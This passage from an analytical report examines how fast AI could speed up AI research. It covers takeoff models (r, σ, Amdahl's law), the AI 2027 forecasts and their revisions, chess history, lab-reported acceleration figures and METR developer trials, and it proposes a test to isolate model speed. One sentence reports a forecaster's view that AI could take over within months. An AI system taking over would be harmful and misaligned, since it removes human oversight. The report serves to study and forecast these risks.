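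|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 months |
| 30 (their assumption) | 7 | 25 | 5½ months |
| 100 | 16 | 57 | 2½ months |

Cutting the speed from 30 to 10 adds about four months. It would add less if the company used the spare chips to run three times as many copies. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponent of 0.32, the multiplier would then be about 20, and the takeoff would last nearly seven months.

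Other assumptions matter far more than the difference between 10 and 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the first of these two stages runs from two weeks to 56 years, mainly because they are unsure how much research it requires. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the forecast for multiplying one intuitive guess by another, which makes the result less certain than any of the guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a similar warning in December 2025, though they saw no way to forecast takeoff without such judgements.

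### When progress accelerates

A speedup makes research faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, this requires software to improve at a faster rate than the growth in research effort needed for further improvements.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts AI takeoff, expresses this with a number r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. More efficient software lets the same chips do more AI research, so effort grows with efficiency. Progress accelerates if

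r > 1

and each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes six months and r stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
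| 4 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best estimate of r fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2, while theirs is about 4. Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power a newer program needs to match an older one. They think this misses abilities that the older method would never reach. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not match the best programs. These estimates are for the start of the takeoff, and r should fall as software approaches its limits.

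Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model with four main inputs: r, the initial speedup when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Serial speed affects the initial speedup. If all the AI researchers ran twice as fast and experiments kept up, every time in the last column of the table would halve, but r would stay the same. A one-time increase in speed therefore can't make progress accelerate if it would otherwise slow down.

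A speed that keeps rising can. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate of improvement in algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research, L is the labour of people and AI copies, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how progress changes as algorithms get better, with a lower φ meaning that ideas get harder to find faster. F combines computing power and labour, and λ is the parallelisation penalty again. If labour can easily replace computing power, growth is explosive when

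φ + λ > 1

For values of φ below 1, this is the same as r > 1, with r = λ / (1 − φ).

If φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, their sum is 0.8, so better algorithms that only add more copies don't produce an explosion. Suppose instead that each improvement makes the existing researchers faster and their experiments keep up. Speed has no parallelisation penalty, so 1 replaces λ and the sum becomes 1.3, which is enough for an explosion. Forecasters therefore have another reason to care whether better software gives AI companies more researchers or faster ones.

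### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Experiments may not keep up, and Whitfill and Wu's model represents this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, and extra labour without extra computing power is useless. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of computing power.

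Amdahl's law is the case where σ = 0.5. Making labour k times as productive then multiplies F by 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k), where f is the weight of labour. The table gives the gain for other values of σ, assuming equal weights on labour and computing power and no parallelisation penalty.

| Speed of labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | about 330 |

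When σ is below 1, explosive growth requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while wages rose, so how much computing power the companies used per employee shows how readily they replaced one with the other. This gave an estimate of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, and experiments near their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

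A thousandfold speedup would transform research if the estimate of 2.58 is right, but would do nothing if the estimate of 0 is right. The data are too weak to decide between them, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time.

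*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model in which Greenblatt uses a middle value, σ = 1. Software progress in this model is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a workforce running k times as fast counts as k times the labour, ten times the speed gives 3.5 times the progress and 30 times gives 6.5. These figures are close to the 4 and 7 in the AI 2027 forecast, but a small group of forecasters who work together produced both sets.

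Economists have kept adding to these models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour and computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as four separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) keeps the parallelisation penalty and assumes that research tasks depend on each other, so the ones AI can't yet do hold back the rest. It leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show whether such shortages would stop an intelligence explosion.

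### Revisions to the AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since given speed a smaller role in its forecasts. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), AI first automates coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best people, and finally improves itself without human help. Faster coding matters less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs come from improving "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and learning from results. In this report's terms, the forecasters moved much of the expected gain from speed to representation.

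That version put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full automation, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

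The group's model had assumed that companies could use better algorithms at once, when in fact they have to train a new AI with them first. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Halstead suspected that other steps were missing too, since real research has many more stages than the model. He therefore gave a 25% chance that such missing steps would make going from automated coding to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything take at least six months.

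The latest forecast is much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

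They incorporated the new figure in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. A simplified model of Davidson's predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can produce an explosion. All these results start from the acceleration itself, so they require no new assumption about how fast an AI thinks. Tadepalli disputes this starting point, arguing that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

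Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they were all responding to the same report. The model is also a weak guide to what comes next, since it gave a probability of less than 4% to what its makers now believe has already happened.

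### How long AI took to cross the human range

The history of games gives some evidence that doesn't depend on these models. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. Translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. She reasoned that if AI takes decades to pass through the human range in each skill, it probably won't take much less time to do so in a combination of many skills.

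AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows that chess programs improved steadily. Turing published the first program for a complete game in 1951, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. From 1984 to 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress and came partly from moving the tests to faster computers.

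The human range in chess is also wide compared with the gains from speed. Grace puts it at about 2,000 Elo points in a rough calculation. If each doubling of speed added 70 points, a program would have to run about 400 million times as fast to cover that range. A thousandfold speedup would cover about a third of it.

Grace gave reasons why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. Progress in chess may have depended mostly on hardware, which improved steadily, while general AI might depend on new algorithms or more training data. People may also gain more from extra brainpower than chess programs do from extra hardware. Using the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that doubling brain size would add 300 Elo points, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware.

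A reader raised a different problem with the comparison. Chess champions differ from beginners in training as well as general intelligence, and perhaps mostly in training. So the time a program takes to go from beginner to champion may be a poor guide to how quickly AI would go from an ordinary person's general intelligence to a genius's.

Since Grace wrote, AI has crossed the range of human ability much more quickly in several cases. Go programs were still weaker than the best human players in January 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following year. In about two years, language models went from solving 12% of the problems in a high-school maths competition to solving nearly all of a set of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

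One of those measures is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that AI can complete half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of how fast this length grows has risen from about 3.3-fold a year to around tenfold. Going from one-minute tasks to tasks that take a month of working time would take nearly eight years at the older rate and about four at the newer one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, when earlier in the year he would have said most of a decade or longer. One reason he gives is the rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answers.

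The slow history of computer chess is compatible with a fast takeoff if AI does the research. People took 46 years to get from Turing's program to Deep Blue. At Greenblatt's guess of 20 times the usual rate, the same progress would take a little over two years. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow 114 years of human research to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, more than twice as long as chess took, but still forecast that it will take only months because they expect AI to speed up research so much.

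## What AI laboratories report about their own research pace

The takeoff forecasts depend on how much faster research goes once AI does much of it, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

### Lines of code

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

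An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code doesn't necessarily achieve 45 times as much. AI may write longer programs than a person would, and engineers may now ask for tools that weren't worth the time to write before. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold increase in code. According to the news site Tokenfeed, the company thought that figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In an internal survey, 130 employees put the gain at about four times, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

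Research as a whole has sped up far less than coding, by a factor of 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic. The two figures can both be right, because by Amdahl's law, making coding 45 times as fast makes research 1.7 times as fast if coding used to take 42% of research time. Even infinitely fast coding would then make research only 1.73 times as fast, so almost all further gains would have to come from other parts of the work. The 42% is only illustrative, because producing 45 times as much code doesn't mean that each coding task takes a forty-fifth of the time.

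### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate computing power. None of them measures how fast the research is going.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the first measure. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (work that AI does entirely on its own).

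By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude models supplied the ratings, so any tendency to overrate AI's role would inflate these shares.

If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming each share of the work takes an equal share of the time. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

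Serial speed probably explains little of the increase between February and August. Ordinary AI services in 2026 still produced text at about the speed Erdil calculated in 2024, though Anthropic's staff may have had access to faster hardware. Better models are a more likely explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, an improvement that extra speed alone wouldn't have produced.

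### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compared how long agents run with how long people work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour, roughly equivalent to each person running one agent around the clock. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

Running time is a misleading measure of the value of speed. If the agents did the same work twice as fast, the figure would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6. It rises when researchers run more agents at once or give them longer tasks, so it mostly reflects how many agents researchers run and how much they trust them.

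The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown. That month, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers increased similar work on other models enough to offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that they had more experiments planned than chips to run them on. If so, faster thinking would do little to speed up their research.

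OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) looks at whether agents succeed. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

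A worked example shows how much these success rates matter. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an agent takes 15 minutes of instruction and checking. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. At ten times human speed, the agent needs 18 minutes, and with a 46% chance of success the average total is

0.3 + 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.17 hours

The task then gets done 1.4 times as fast as before. The table gives the result for other success rates and speeds.

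| Agent's chance of success | Agent at 10 times human speed | Agent at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 46% | 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 79% | 2.5 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast |

Making the agent ten times faster helps less than raising its success rate from 46% to 79%. Speed would matter more if the agent could recognise its own failures and try again, because a fast agent could make several attempts before a person had to step in. Speed also matters less because researchers can do other work while an agent runs.

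People often step in before a task fails. In OpenAI's September data, they intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, so people were still making most of the decisions about which research to do. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

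### Google DeepMind and measures of progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, but Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and a larger organisational effort.

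A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He used the term to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

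Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with the October finding. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress was not accelerating. Progress may also have sped up since October, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that could show this. Companies also have reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic in an interview.

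A capability index comes closer to measuring progress than the amount of code written does, but a change in it can have many causes. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster around April 2024. Agents did little AI research then, so they can't have caused much of the change. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. The new methods of training and using reasoning models seem to have raised the rate of progress without researchers working faster.

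AI's ability to discover such methods still looked weak in an experiment from October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a paper the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. This is an early result based on a single paper, but the agents' speed was not enough for them to find an equally good idea.

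### METR's trials with software developers

Company figures don't show how fast the same people would have worked without AI. METR measured this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

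Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the models wrote code far faster than the developers could. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, reviewing the AI's output and waiting for it. A faster model would have shortened only the waiting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). If Anthropic's 130 employees made an error of the same size, their estimate of a fourfold gain would fall to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether their error was this large, since they were judging much better models.

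METR began a second round in August 2025 with some of the same developers and many new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI had probably become more useful, but neither of the later results clearly differs from zero. Both may also understate how much AI helped. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the study's design for this reason.

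One reader of the first trial warned against applying its result to AI companies, whose staff are unusually skilled with these tools. The reader added that an average can be misleading for research, because a few people who gain a great deal may produce most of the progress. The trials also compared working with AI to working without it, so their results don't separate the effect of the model's speed from that of the quality of its work.

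### A test that would isolate speed

The company figures all combine the effects of faster work, more copies, better models and more hardware, but they still put a rough upper limit on what speed has contributed so far. If AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, and the other changes didn't slow it, then speed alone accounts for at most a factor of 1.7. This limit applies only to the agents and working methods of 2026, not to much faster or more independent systems.

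A company could directly measure the effect of model speed on its research pace by serving the same model to its researchers at two speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell models in ordinary and fast modes, so they have the equipment for such a test. Neither they nor Google DeepMind appears to have published one.

The company would assign projects to the two speeds at random. If researchers chose, they would pick the fast mode for work they expected it to help, which would spoil the comparison. Both groups would need the same model, effort setting and number of chips for experiments. Fast serving uses more chips per token, so the faster group might otherwise have fewer left for its experiments. The company could even serve everyone from the fast hardware and delay the text for half the projects.

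The test would then record how long each project took, and judges who didn't know each team's speed would evaluate the results. With a fixed token limit, the test would show how much sooner researchers get similar results. With a fixed deadline and no token limit, it would show whether they use the extra speed to get better results.

Amdahl's law could be used with the first result to forecast the effect of even faster models. Suppose a model that runs 2.5 times as fast shortens projects by 12%. The speedup removes 60% of the time spent waiting for the model, so waiting must have taken up 20% of the original project time. An infinitely fast model would then make projects only 1.25 times as fast, unless researchers changed how they worked. They probably would, for example by staying with one problem instead of switching between several agents, so the test should last for weeks to capture such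 changes.

The trial would also need many tasks. METR's 246 tasks gave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 3,400 tasks of similar variability, which a company with hundreds of researchers could collect quickly. Researchers would have less reason to withhold tasks than METR's developers did, because both groups in the trial would have the AI.

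A third group could have several agents at ordinary speed, together using as many chips as one fast agent. Comparing this group with the fast agent would measure the parallelisation penalty.
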